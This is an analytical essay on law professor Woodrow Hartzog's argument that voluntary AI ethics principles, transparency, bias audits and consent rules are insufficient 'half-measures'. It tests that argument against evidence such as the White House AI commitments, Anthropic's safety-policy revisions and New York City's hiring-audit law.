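# Woodrow Hartzog's Case Against AI Self-Regulation and Ethics Principles as "Half-Measures"

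## What Hartzog argues and where the argument comes from

Woodrow Hartzog is a law professor at Boston University who writes about privacy and how the design of technology influences its users. Since 2023 he has applied that work to artificial intelligence. He uses the term "half-measure" for a policy that is not enough by itself to address the risks of AI. He argues that the term fits most of what companies and lawmakers in the United States have offered so far, such as voluntary promises, statements of ethics, disclosure rules, audits, and efforts to make AI systems less biased. He wants lawmakers to keep these policies and add rules that forbid or require particular conduct.

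Hartzog made the case to Congress on September 12, 2023, at a hearing on AI legislation held by the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Four days earlier, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, had released a framework for an AI law that included an independent oversight body. Hartzog testified beside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally. In his *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), he told the senators that the industry's favored policies would not protect the public, "whether individually or collectively". He asked for legal duties that users cannot sign away and for outright bans on the most dangerous uses.

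### What counts as a half-measure

Hartzog has defined "half-measures" in two different ways. In the testimony, they are approaches that are necessary but insufficient and that, in isolation, may give lawmakers a false sense of having done enough. He later expanded the testimony into an essay, *Against AI Half Measures*, with the privacy scholar Neil Richards, Ryan Durrie and Jordan Francis. It circulated as a draft in 2025 and appeared in the *Florida Law Review* in January 2026, in the same issue as Lu's *Regulating AI Harms* (2026). The draft defines a half-measure only by its strength, without reference to its effect on lawmakers, as a policy "not forceful or decisive enough" to meet the dangers that AI poses to individuals and society. Such policies are often procedural, prescribing steps but not outcomes. Others cover too little or cannot be enforced.

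On either definition, whether a policy is a half-measure depends on the other rules that accompany it. A disclosure rule is a half-measure on its own, but it can form part of a serious law if legislators combine it with duties and liability. Hartzog and his co-authors say that bills of this broader kind are laying the groundwork for "full-measures".

Hartzog named four half-measures to the Senate:

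- **Transparency.** Companies disclose how their systems work or when they use them. Seeing into a system does not give anyone the power to change it.
- **Bias mitigation.** Developers change a system so that its errors or outcomes differ less between groups of people. A system that works equally well for everyone can still serve to manipulate or dominate them.
- **Ethics principles.** Companies promise to behave well, usually with no penalty if they do not.
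- **Individual control.** People get consent forms, rights over their data or ownership of their creations, while the company still designs the choices they face.

Hartzog treats audits, assessments and certifications as the form that half-measures often take, not as a fifth item. An audit can be used to make a system transparent, check it for bias or build ethics into its design, and it has the same weaknesses as the standard the auditor applies.

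He also thinks that all four tend to skip the prior question of whether a particular system should exist or be used at all. Face surveillance is his usual example. A legislator who starts by asking how accurate the cameras must be has already accepted that they will be used.

Hartzog still supports the four policies, which he called "vital" in the testimony and again in *We Need Stronger Safeguards from Artificial Intelligence*, a Boston University article he wrote after the hearing. He told the senators that bias mitigation deserves attention, money and regulation, and that people subject to automated decisions have a right to know the basis for them.

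The later essay, however, ranks them. Hartzog and colleagues call transparency "foundational and stackable", meaning that other rules can build on it. They give the same label to technical improvement, a category that includes bias mitigation and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organizations use data while exposing less of it. They call self-imposed standards such as ethics codes "ineffective". They say much the same of bills that only set up a committee to study AI, though they acknowledge an exception in Connecticut, where a working group's efforts contributed to a substantive bill that passed the state Senate in 2024. They give individual control neither label, granting that it offers limited protection in some settings but warning that it can also backfire.

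The ranking is less precise than it looks. The authors fault ethics codes for lacking outside constraints and sanctions, but a disclosure rule on its own lacks these too. In their introduction, they call half-measures in general "ultimately ineffective", but they later include voluntary ethics codes among the measures worth pursuing. The distinction makes most sense if it is about what a later law can use. A regulator can act on information that a company had to disclose, whereas a company can rewrite its own code whenever following it becomes expensive.

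### Two claims with different consequences

Hartzog makes two claims about half-measures, which require different evidence. The insufficiency claim is that half-measures alone do not prevent or remedy serious harm. The stronger legitimation claim is that they also make harmful AI look acceptable and delay real rules. Hartzog often combines the two. For example, he told the senators that stand-alone half-measures provide "merely a veneer of accountability" while failing to prevent the more serious harms.

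The difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to support a weak bill. If only the insufficiency claim is true, the bill does little harm, and legislators can strengthen it later. But if the legitimation claim is true, the bill may leave people worse off than no bill would, because it persuades legislators and the public that the matter is settled.

Hartzog's main example is facial recognition. He says lawmakers and companies first responded to the technology by calling for transparency, ethical principles, less bias and consent, while companies large and small scraped faces and other personal data from the open web. This is decent evidence for the insufficiency claim, since the scraping went ahead. It is much weaker evidence for the legitimation claim. To show that milder options caused delay, Hartzog would need to give some reason to think legislators would have banned the practice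 without them, and he doesn't.

A 2024 Maryland law on police use of facial recognition is a more relevant example. Hartzog and colleagues concede that the law may contain meaningful limits, but they argue that Maryland also legitimized the practice by regulating it. That is plausible, though it would be true of almost any law that permits something under conditions, even a strict one. Hartzog usually presents legitimation as a risk, and the claim is best read that way. He says that ethics principles "can even delay" rules and that half-measures may give the impression that lawmakers have done enough.

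### Why he expects weak rules to fail

Hartzog (2024) gives his fullest reasons for both claims in *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, an essay based on the party game in which a player makes three statements and the others guess which is false. His two truths are that industry will take everything it can and that we will get used to it, and his lie is that companies will do all this for our benefit.

Hartzog argues that industry takes "everything it can" because AI runs on data and companies were hoarding data years before they knew what to do with it. He cites a Consumer Reports study which found that nearly 48,000 companies had sent Facebook data about a single user. He expects companies to take people's time, attention and labor in the same way. Restraint by one company does not help much, because a less scrupulous one takes the business. Google held back from facial recognition because it feared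 the tool's dangers, and then Clearview AI and PimEyes went ahead with it. His footnotes, however, include a case of restraint in which Meta shut down Facebook's facial recognition system and deleted more than a billion face prints, although a spokesman would not rule out putting the technology into the company's glasses. So "everything it can" describes a strong pressure that some companies resist for a time.

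Hartzog describes a cycle through which people get used to invasive technology. A company announces a tool that many people find creepy. Critics object, the company reassures them, and people are uncomfortable at first but then stop noticing. Lawmakers may add what Hartzog calls "a few procedural hurdles like impact assessments". Then a more invasive tool arrives. This is the closest he comes to explaining how half-measures confer legitimacy, because they are one of the steps by which an invasive product becomes ordinary.

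The cycle matters legally because American privacy law often protects only what people reasonably expect to keep private, so its protection shrinks as they come to expect less. With the philosopher Evan Selinger and the researcher Johanna Gunawan, Hartzog calls the small encroachments "privacy nicks". Each is too slight to count as a legal harm, but together they lower people's expectations of privacy.

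Hartzog himself raises the obvious objection that people once found caller ID, turn-by-turn GPS directions and Facebook's News Feed creepy but later came to love them, so they may be right to relax about AI too. He concedes that this will probably happen with some tools. But he denies that comfort shows a tool to be harmless, because people get used to a tool without thinking about it and so never get the chance to deliberate before it is entrenched. This is a good answer to anyone who infers safety from acceptance, but it doesn't help a legislator judge whether a new product is more like caller ID or face surveillance, which requires examining the particular product.

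The lie, for Hartzog, concerns motive. He does not deny that many AI tools will benefit people, but he argues that companies exist to make money for their owners and use public benefits as a pretext for moving into parts of life that they have not yet turned into data. He overreaches in places. For instance, he writes that Google cut "don't be evil" from its code of conduct, but his own footnote quotes a report that the phrase survived in the last line. A profit motive by itself also proves little, because grocers and plumbers have one too. Hartzog accepts this and rests his argument on an imbalance of power. An AI company, he says, can hold a great deal of information about its users and control the whole environment in which they make choices, so it can profit at their expense in ways that a grocer cannot. His main remedy is therefore a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies to act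 against the best interests of the people who rely on them.

### The precedent of privacy law

Hartzog sees a precedent in American privacy law, which has relied on notice and consent for about thirty years. He called the record of this procedural approach "a spectacular failure". A company publishes a policy that describes what it does with people's data, and people agree by clicking a button. In theory this gives individuals control, but Hartzog told the senators that people can click only on the options the company gives them, and the company has a strong incentive to design those options so that they say yes. More choices make matters worse, because they overwhelm people.

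The phrase is important to the testimony, which supports it only with a footnote. The footnote cites comments on commercial surveillance that Hartzog, Richards and Francis sent in November 2022 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The AI argument therefore grew directly out of the privacy one. For the claim that companies reduce assessments and audits to box-checking, Hartzog relies on *Industry Unbound* (2021), the legal scholar Ari Waldman's book on privacy work inside technology companies.

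Some of privacy law worked, even by Hartzog's own account. He and his co-authors credit the FTC with winning substantive settlements from companies, and they point to the nearly $200 million in fines that the Federal Communications Commission imposed on wireless carriers in April 2024 for illegally sharing customers' locations. The analogy is therefore mainly an argument against rules that rely on ordinary people to read, understand and choose. It applies less directly to a duty to report to a regulator or admit an outside auditor, which requires nothing from the user and whose results depend on what the regulator or auditor can do next.

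The argument moved from privacy to AI in 2023. That April, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, asked the public whether AI accountability practices could have a meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. Richards, Hartzog and Francis replied on June 12 on behalf of the Cordell Institute, a research center at Washington University in St. Louis. Three months later, Hartzog drew on those comments in his Senate testimony, which he based on research with Richards and Durrie. In *Against AI Half Measures*, the four co-authors still treat NTIA's question as the central one and answer "no".

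### A harder line on AI in institutions

Hartzog's most recent work on AI is more pessimistic. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Hartzog and his Boston University colleague Jessica Silbey argue that AI systems are likely to destroy the institutions democracy depends on, including the rule of law, universities and a free press. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and roles of a field such as law or medicine, rather than a particular court or hospital.

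They describe three ways in which AI wears down these norms. People hand skilled work to AI, and their own expertise declines. Automated decisions remove the moments when colleagues would have argued and reconsidered. AI also replaces dealings between people, so they lose the habit of working toward a common purpose. All this happens even when people use the systems as designed.

Hartzog's work with Silbey is more critical of AI than his 2023 Senate testimony. He told the Senate that AI systems had proven useful, that going straight to guardrails sometimes works well, and that lawmakers should not ban AI across the board. With Silbey he writes that AI is a "poison pill" for institutions "even in its most optimal deployments", though they limit the argument to AI as currently designed. He once questioned whether a system should be used at all mainly in the case of face surveillance, but now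 asks this about chatbots, predictive systems and automated decisions wherever an institution adopts them. He has not entirely abandoned his milder view. The draft of *Against AI Half Measures* still rejects a reflexive ban, and that paper and the one with Silbey were published in the same year.

Hartzog and Silbey published their paper in the *UC Law Journal* in 2026 and discussed it that March in interviews with Rozenshtein (2026), in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, and with Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. Andrew Perlman published a response, which Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, discussed together with the original paper.

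Hartzog still sees law as the answer. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the paper closes by warning that without rules "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution". But Hartzog and Silbey also observe that even well-intentioned rules often get watered down when people have strong incentives to make money or finish the job quickly. They mean this as a reason to distrust guardrails, though it is also a problem for Hartzog's own proposals, since a duty of loyalty or a ban would have to withstand the same pressure.

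## Judging voluntary commitments and ethics principles

Hartzog has not written a checklist for judging a company's promises, but his reasons for distrusting ethics codes amount to one. Five questions run through Hartzog's Senate testimony and the essays that followed it:

1. Is the promise specific enough to break? Some statements are so vague or self-serving that nobody can hold a company to them.
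2. Does it touch anything profitable? Hartzog expects companies to renounce practices that were never part of their business and stay silent about "the dubious tools that can make them money".
3. Can an outsider impose a penalty? An ethics board that cannot stop a product does not count.
4. Did it shape the design? Principles come too late if a company adopts them after building the tool.
5. Does it survive a rival who ignores it? Hartzog doubts that every company in an unregulated industry will hold out while there is so much money to make.

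A promise can fail some of these tests and still do good, since a company may keep its word even if nobody checks. But if a promise is too vague to break, the other four hardly matter, because no one can tell whether the company has kept it.

### Principles that anyone can endorse

A company can endorse ethics principles such as "fairness" or "human values" without giving up a product. Jessica Fjeld and four colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent sets of AI principles and found eight common themes: fairness, privacy, safety, transparency, accountability, human control, professional responsibility and human values. This overlap is better evidence of a shared vocabulary than of restraint. As Hartzog and colleagues note, 64% of the documents mentioned human rights, but only five used them as a framework. Fjeld and her co-authors thought principles alone were unlikely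 to be "more than gently persuasive" and that their effect would depend on the laws, policies and working habits around them.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo explained in 2021 that there are so many of these documents because an organization can write principles by itself, whereas a law requires consensus and a rigid process. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM, the White House, the Department of Defense, the US Chamber of Commerce and the OECD all wrote principles, while the law barely changed. Calo accepts that common principles can lay a foundation for social change, but he says they are "no substitute for law and official policy". Hartzog adds that companies have gone on to build dubious systems despite their principles. He cites press reports on IBM's video surveillance program in the Philippines under Rodrigo Duterte and on Dragonfly, Google's project for a censored search engine.

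### When a rival ignores the promise

A sincere company can still fail the question about rivals. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, Hartzog relies on reporting by Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* about facial recognition tools that Google and Facebook did not dare release. Their restraint does well on the other questions that a company can answer alone, because it concerned a tool people would pay for and determined what the two companies built into their services. But it did not keep face search off the market, because Clearview AI and PimEyes supplied it.

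The restraint had some value, since it kept the tool out of two of the most widely used services in the world. How much a rival's conduct matters depends on the purpose of the promise. A company's promise not to train AI on its users' private messages benefits those users whatever its competitors do, but a promise to withhold a dangerous capability so that nobody has it fails if even one competitor releases it. Hartzog quotes a 2023 prediction by the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma that companies would not follow "the Anthropic model of cautious research" once safety meant giving up a competitive advantage. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since revised its own promises for much the same reason.

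### What companies did after promising

The fullest record of whether AI companies kept their promises covers eight commitments that the White House obtained from them in 2023. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behavior, to report publicly on what the models can do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it.

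Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributes many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording, such as a pledge to commit "generally" to "protecting children". A regulator would also struggle to decide whether a company had kept a promise worded this way.

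OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Their next-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with eight companies at zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues point out the market already encourages. Hartzog would predict this pattern, since companies also advertise their models by describing what they can do.

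The scores measure disclosure, however, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to disclose. A company that scored zero on security may have protected its weights without disclosing how. The scoring was generous in other ways. Meta earned credit for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though its end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child exploitation on its platforms. A high score also cannot show that the promise changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that followed, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fit the commitments better. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not verify the promises, because nobody had created a way to monitor them, but only indirect evidence for the insufficiency claim, which is about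 harm.

A later pledge, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, is easier to check. Twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they considered intolerable. Publishing a document is one of the easiest things a company can promise, but eight of the 20 had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

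### How Anthropic rewrote its safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, was a stronger promise than most. The first version, from September 2023, listed dangerous capabilities and matched them with safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) says the policy spurred it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. These were part of the stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that the company activated in May 2025.

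The company also loosened the policy where it proved awkward. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits to finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version allowed six months. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that rushing tests made them worse, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks in question. These may be good reasons, but Anthropic had to convince only its own leadership.

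Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it replaced its general commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally, because if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Here a company applies Hartzog's argument about rivals to itself. Anthropic still promises to delay development when it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it needs to catch up with them. In both cases, it has less reason to fear that a careless rival will overtake it.

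The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Formally, the company amended what it had always called a living document. For anyone who relied on the pledge, there is little difference between amending it and breaking it. Readers of any voluntary policy should therefore look for the amendment clause as well as the promises, and check whether anyone outside the company can block a change.

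Events in November 2026 complicate this picture. On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had reached a policy threshold concerning AI research doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had judged by "what we expect from future models". By the end of the month, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

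Anthropic's pause is a counterexample to any claim that AI companies never give up revenue for safety, but it does not refute Hartzog's claim, which is about industry "as a whole". The pause came after Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause, so the written commitment was a poor guide to what the company would do. Because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic can also end it.

### Do weak measures delay strong ones?

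The legitimation claim is harder to test because it depends on what lawmakers would otherwise have done. Hartzog and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, which the academic Ben Wagner calls "ethics washing". When researchers find that a product does harm, the company points to its charter and ethics board, and the criticism loses force. Showing that this delayed a law would require a stronger proposal with a real chance of passing and some sign that lawmakers shelved it because the weaker measure existed. Such signs would include an amendment that replaced the stronger measure with the weaker one, or letters in which lobbyists cited a voluntary code as a reason to wait.

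New York City may be such a case. In 2017 the city created a task force to examine how its automated decision systems could harm people. The legal scholar Julia Powles warned in the *New Yorker* that the task was "Sisyphean", because the members had no meaningful authority to make agencies and contractors disclose anything. This lack of authority supports the insufficiency claim. The legitimation claim depends on whether council members gave up a stronger bill to get the task force, which Hartzog and colleagues do not examine.

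The effect of Maryland's 2024 law on police use of facial recognition depends on what would have happened without it. The law restricted police if they were already using the technology with no statute governing it, but it may have prevented a ban if legislators were close to passing one. Hartzog and colleagues say that the law legitimized police use, but they do not say which of these situations Maryland was in. A later attempt at a ban that failed because opponents pointed to the 2024 law would be much better evidence of legitimization.

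In Connecticut, by contrast, the AI working group helped produce a stronger bill, which political opposition stopped through the threat of a veto. Hartzog and colleagues treat Connecticut as an exception, but they don't count how many other groups failed. They do cite a Brennan Center report that at least 12 states had created similar bodies by November 2023. Someone could compare how soon those states passed binding rules with how soon states without such bodies did.

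The newest test of Hartzog's argument, still unresolved, is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". But the White House was also considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord will have been a step toward law if that happens, but it will give Hartzog a clear example of delay if officials or companies instead cite it as a reason not to legislate.

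### The case for soft law

Soft law, meaning norms that no court enforces, has serious defenders, who argue first that it is fast. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Companies could revise these policies as they learned, which mattered because the tests were immature. Anthropic found that when its models approached a threshold, sometimes no one could tell whether they had crossed it. A legislature that had fixed the threshold in a statute would have had the same trouble.

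In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how one company's norms might spread to others, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that competition also pushes companies away from such practices. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, which makes the effect believable but gives little idea of its size.

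Lawmakers can then write the norm into law. Anthropic points out that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act now require leading developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, and GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for these laws. This is the best evidence against the idea that voluntary measures merely stall legislation. But the laws adopted the procedural part of the voluntary policies, the duty to write and publish a framework. If they had included the pledge to pause, Anthropic could not have withdrawn it on its own in 2026. Hartzog could fairly reply that the companies' example led lawmakers to settle for requiring documents.

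Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in different countries more easily than statutes can. The Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul pledge alongside American companies, and no single legislature could have compelled them all to do so. However, none of the three Chinese companies had published a framework by November 2025. Commitments can also remain in place after a change of government. President Biden's executive order on AI was revoked, but the commitments his White House obtained from companies were still in place when Wang and colleagues wrote.

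Hartzog answers the argument from speed by saying that law does not have to be slow. Rules about a particular technology may go out of date, but broad standards can cover products that their drafters never imagined. He and his co-authors cite the FTC, which has applied century-old consumer protection principles to false advertising, privacy policies and weak data security. The defenders of soft law do not offer it as a replacement for statutes. Amodei wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. He and Hartzog therefore disagree less about whether to legislate than about which rules to write and how much voluntary action can achieve in the meantime.

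### Broken promises as deception

A voluntary promise can also have legal force in the United States, so an outsider can sometimes penalize a company for breaking one, even when the promise mentions no penalty. The FTC may act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promises one thing and does another may have deceived them. Hartzog and the privacy scholar Daniel Solove documented how the agency enforced companies' privacy policies in this way.

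This partly answers Hartzog's objection, but how far depends on how the commitment is worded. Anthropic's current policy says "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", which refers to its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. A regulator could check that against the facts. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals, and it would be hard to prove deception if the company missed one after an honest attempt. Such goals can still be useful. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met a goal for testing its own safeguards almost three months early, although the company set the goal and graded the result itself.

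Enforcement may encourage vagueness, because a company's lawyers can reduce the risk of a deception case by promising less. A company can also announce a change of policy before it changes its conduct, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Deception cases punish companies for conduct that contradicts their statements, whether or not that conduct is harmful. To stop a business that openly sells face searches and never promised not to, the FTC would have to show that the practice itself is unfair, or lawmakers would have to forbid it.

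## Judging transparency, audit, bias and consent rules

Unlike a promise, a law that requires disclosure, an audit or consent is not something a company can withdraw, but the company may be able to obey it and carry on as before. To judge whether a disclosure rule would change anything, Hartzog and his colleagues borrow three questions from the researchers Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford: what should people be able to see, how will seeing it help them understand the system, and how will that understanding lead to change? Hartzog and his colleagues think lawmakers too often leave out the last question.

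Ananny and Crawford identified ten limits of transparency, four of which are especially useful for evaluating a draft rule. Disclosure changes little if nobody can act on it or if the people responsible have nothing to fear from exposure. A company can release so much material that the damaging part is hard to find. Individuals have to find and interpret the information and compare systems themselves. Timing also matters, because a regulator can use information released before a launch to stop a product, while information released afterward mainly helps injured people show what went wrong.

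Some laws require disclosure without requiring safeguards. California's Assembly Bill 302, enacted in October 2023, requires the state's technology department to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or propose to use. For each system, the department must describe the measures "in place, if any" against biased or inaccurate decisions. If an agency has no such measures, the department can comply by recording that fact.

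### A hiring law worked through with numbers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* goes further, because it requires someone to measure bias. It covers software that helps employers screen job applicants or choose employees for promotion. Since enforcement began in July 2023, an employer using such a tool has needed an independent audit from the past year, a public summary of the results, and a notice to candidates at least ten business days in advance.

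The auditor must calculate an "impact ratio", which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women:

- Selection rate for men: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5
- Selection rate for women: 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3
- Impact ratio for women: 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to select 40 women.

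Under Local Law 144, an employer may keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.6. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit's results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The detailed regulations contain no pass mark either. In the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a worked example about a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" ends with a table of results that includes an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

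The required ratio can also miss a gap in who gets interviewed. When a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for all applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

### What employers and the city did

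In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weaker evidence about other parts of the job market.

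The other employers did not necessarily break the law. A tool falls under the regulations only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring, so two companies can use identical software and only one may need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

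Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The study puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One would expect so few if employers withheld poor results, but this doesn't prove that they did.

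Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered a larger set of 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. A single audit contains many ratios, so this figure is not directly comparable with nine out of 386. They also found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To test the effect of these gaps, the researchers took each group in turn and assumed that all the applicants with missing data belonged to it. In the worst case, where the tool had selected none of these applicants, 70% of the ratios would fall below 0.8. The figure drops to 28% if these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the rest. Some audits used scores from a random-number generator, so their results had no clear connection to real applicants.

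The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. His staff judged enforcement "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticized how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. Among 32 companies, the department had found one potential violation where state auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One reason, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), is that the department struggled to spot violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Relying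 on complaints also works poorly when applicants don't know that software screened them.

Local Law 144 does badly on all three of Ananny and Crawford's questions. Applicants can rarely find an audit, they learn little from it if they do, and the law attaches no consequence to a bad result. This is good evidence against this law but weaker evidence against procedural rules in general, because the city could make the law much better while keeping it procedural. It could create a public register of audits, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, and give its inspectors the power to demand records.

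A pass mark alone would not be enough either. If the city banned every tool with a ratio below 0.8 and changed nothing else, employers would have an even stronger reason to decide that the law did not cover them. The law also seems to have changed some conduct in its current form. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses hiring software elsewhere but chose not to use it for jobs in New York City.

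### Fairness as a political choice

On bias rules, Hartzog argues that choosing a mathematical definition of fairness is a political decision, a point he takes from the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman.

The hiring example shows why. Suppose that 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women are qualified, and that a tool selects exactly those 80 people. It makes no mistakes, yet its impact ratio is 0.6. To reach 0.8 without turning away a qualified man, it would have to select ten unqualified women. People who define fairness as an absence of errors will prefer the first result, and people who define it as similar selection rates will prefer the second. More data will not settle the disagreement, partly because someone has to judge what "qualified" means. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski gives a similar example from criminal justice in *The Developing Law of AI* (2023). A tool that accurately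 predicts convictions also reproduces past decisions about where to send police and which crimes to punish with prison.

Hartzog told the Senate that lawmakers must make this choice, because companies will otherwise adopt fragmented and self-serving definitions. He wants lawmakers to treat the unequal effects of AI systems as a civil rights issue. This amounts to an argument for better bias rules. New York City chose a measure but did not decide how large a gap is acceptable, so in practice employers decide unless somebody sues.

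### When accuracy makes a system more dangerous

Hartzog's second argument is that accurate AI systems are, "if anything, more dangerous", because powerful organizations find them more useful, though whether he is right depends on what the systems are used for.

Facial recognition is the best case for Hartzog's argument. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that systems trained on white men's faces were notably bad at identifying Black women. A more accurate system would save some people from mistaken arrest, but it would also help police track everyone in public more accurately. Kaminski calls using accurate facial recognition this way a political choice with consequences for privacy and democracy. Even here, Hartzog's argument needs a further condition, because greater accuracy is most dangerous when the law sets no limit on whom police may track. If police had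 to obtain a warrant for each search, greater accuracy might well reduce the total harm.

The argument is much weaker in medicine. If software that looks for cancer in photographs of skin misses more tumors on dark skin, correcting that bias would save lives, and the patient and the doctor both want an accurate diagnosis. But a life insurer could use the same software to scan applicants' photographs and reject those with early signs of disease, in which case its accuracy would work against the applicants.

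A useful question is whether the people a system assesses would want it to be right about them. This test is rough, since an innocent suspect also wants an accurate match, but it distinguishes a doctor's use of a system from an insurer's, which measuring bias cannot do.

Bias audits also fail to detect tools that don't work. Kaminski would ban hiring software marketed as able to read an applicant's personality or emotions, because it has no scientific basis and typically discriminates. A tool that chose applicants by tossing a coin would be useless for hiring, but with enough applicants its impact ratio would be close to 1 for every group, so it would do very well in New York's audit. Someone has to ask whether a tool should be in use at all, which the audit does not require.

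### Why consent does not fill the gap

Disclosure laws often rely on people to protect themselves once they have the information. Hartzog's objection to privacy notices applies to these laws too, because the company still controls how the choice is presented. It can hide an option, describe a risk in soothing language, or keep asking "are you sure?" until the person gives in.

The choice that Local Law 144 offers applicants can have little value. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the regulations do not require the employer to provide one, so someone who objects to the software may have to give up the job. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages in their searches and often did not find the notice or the audit, even though they had training and did not depend on the result for income.

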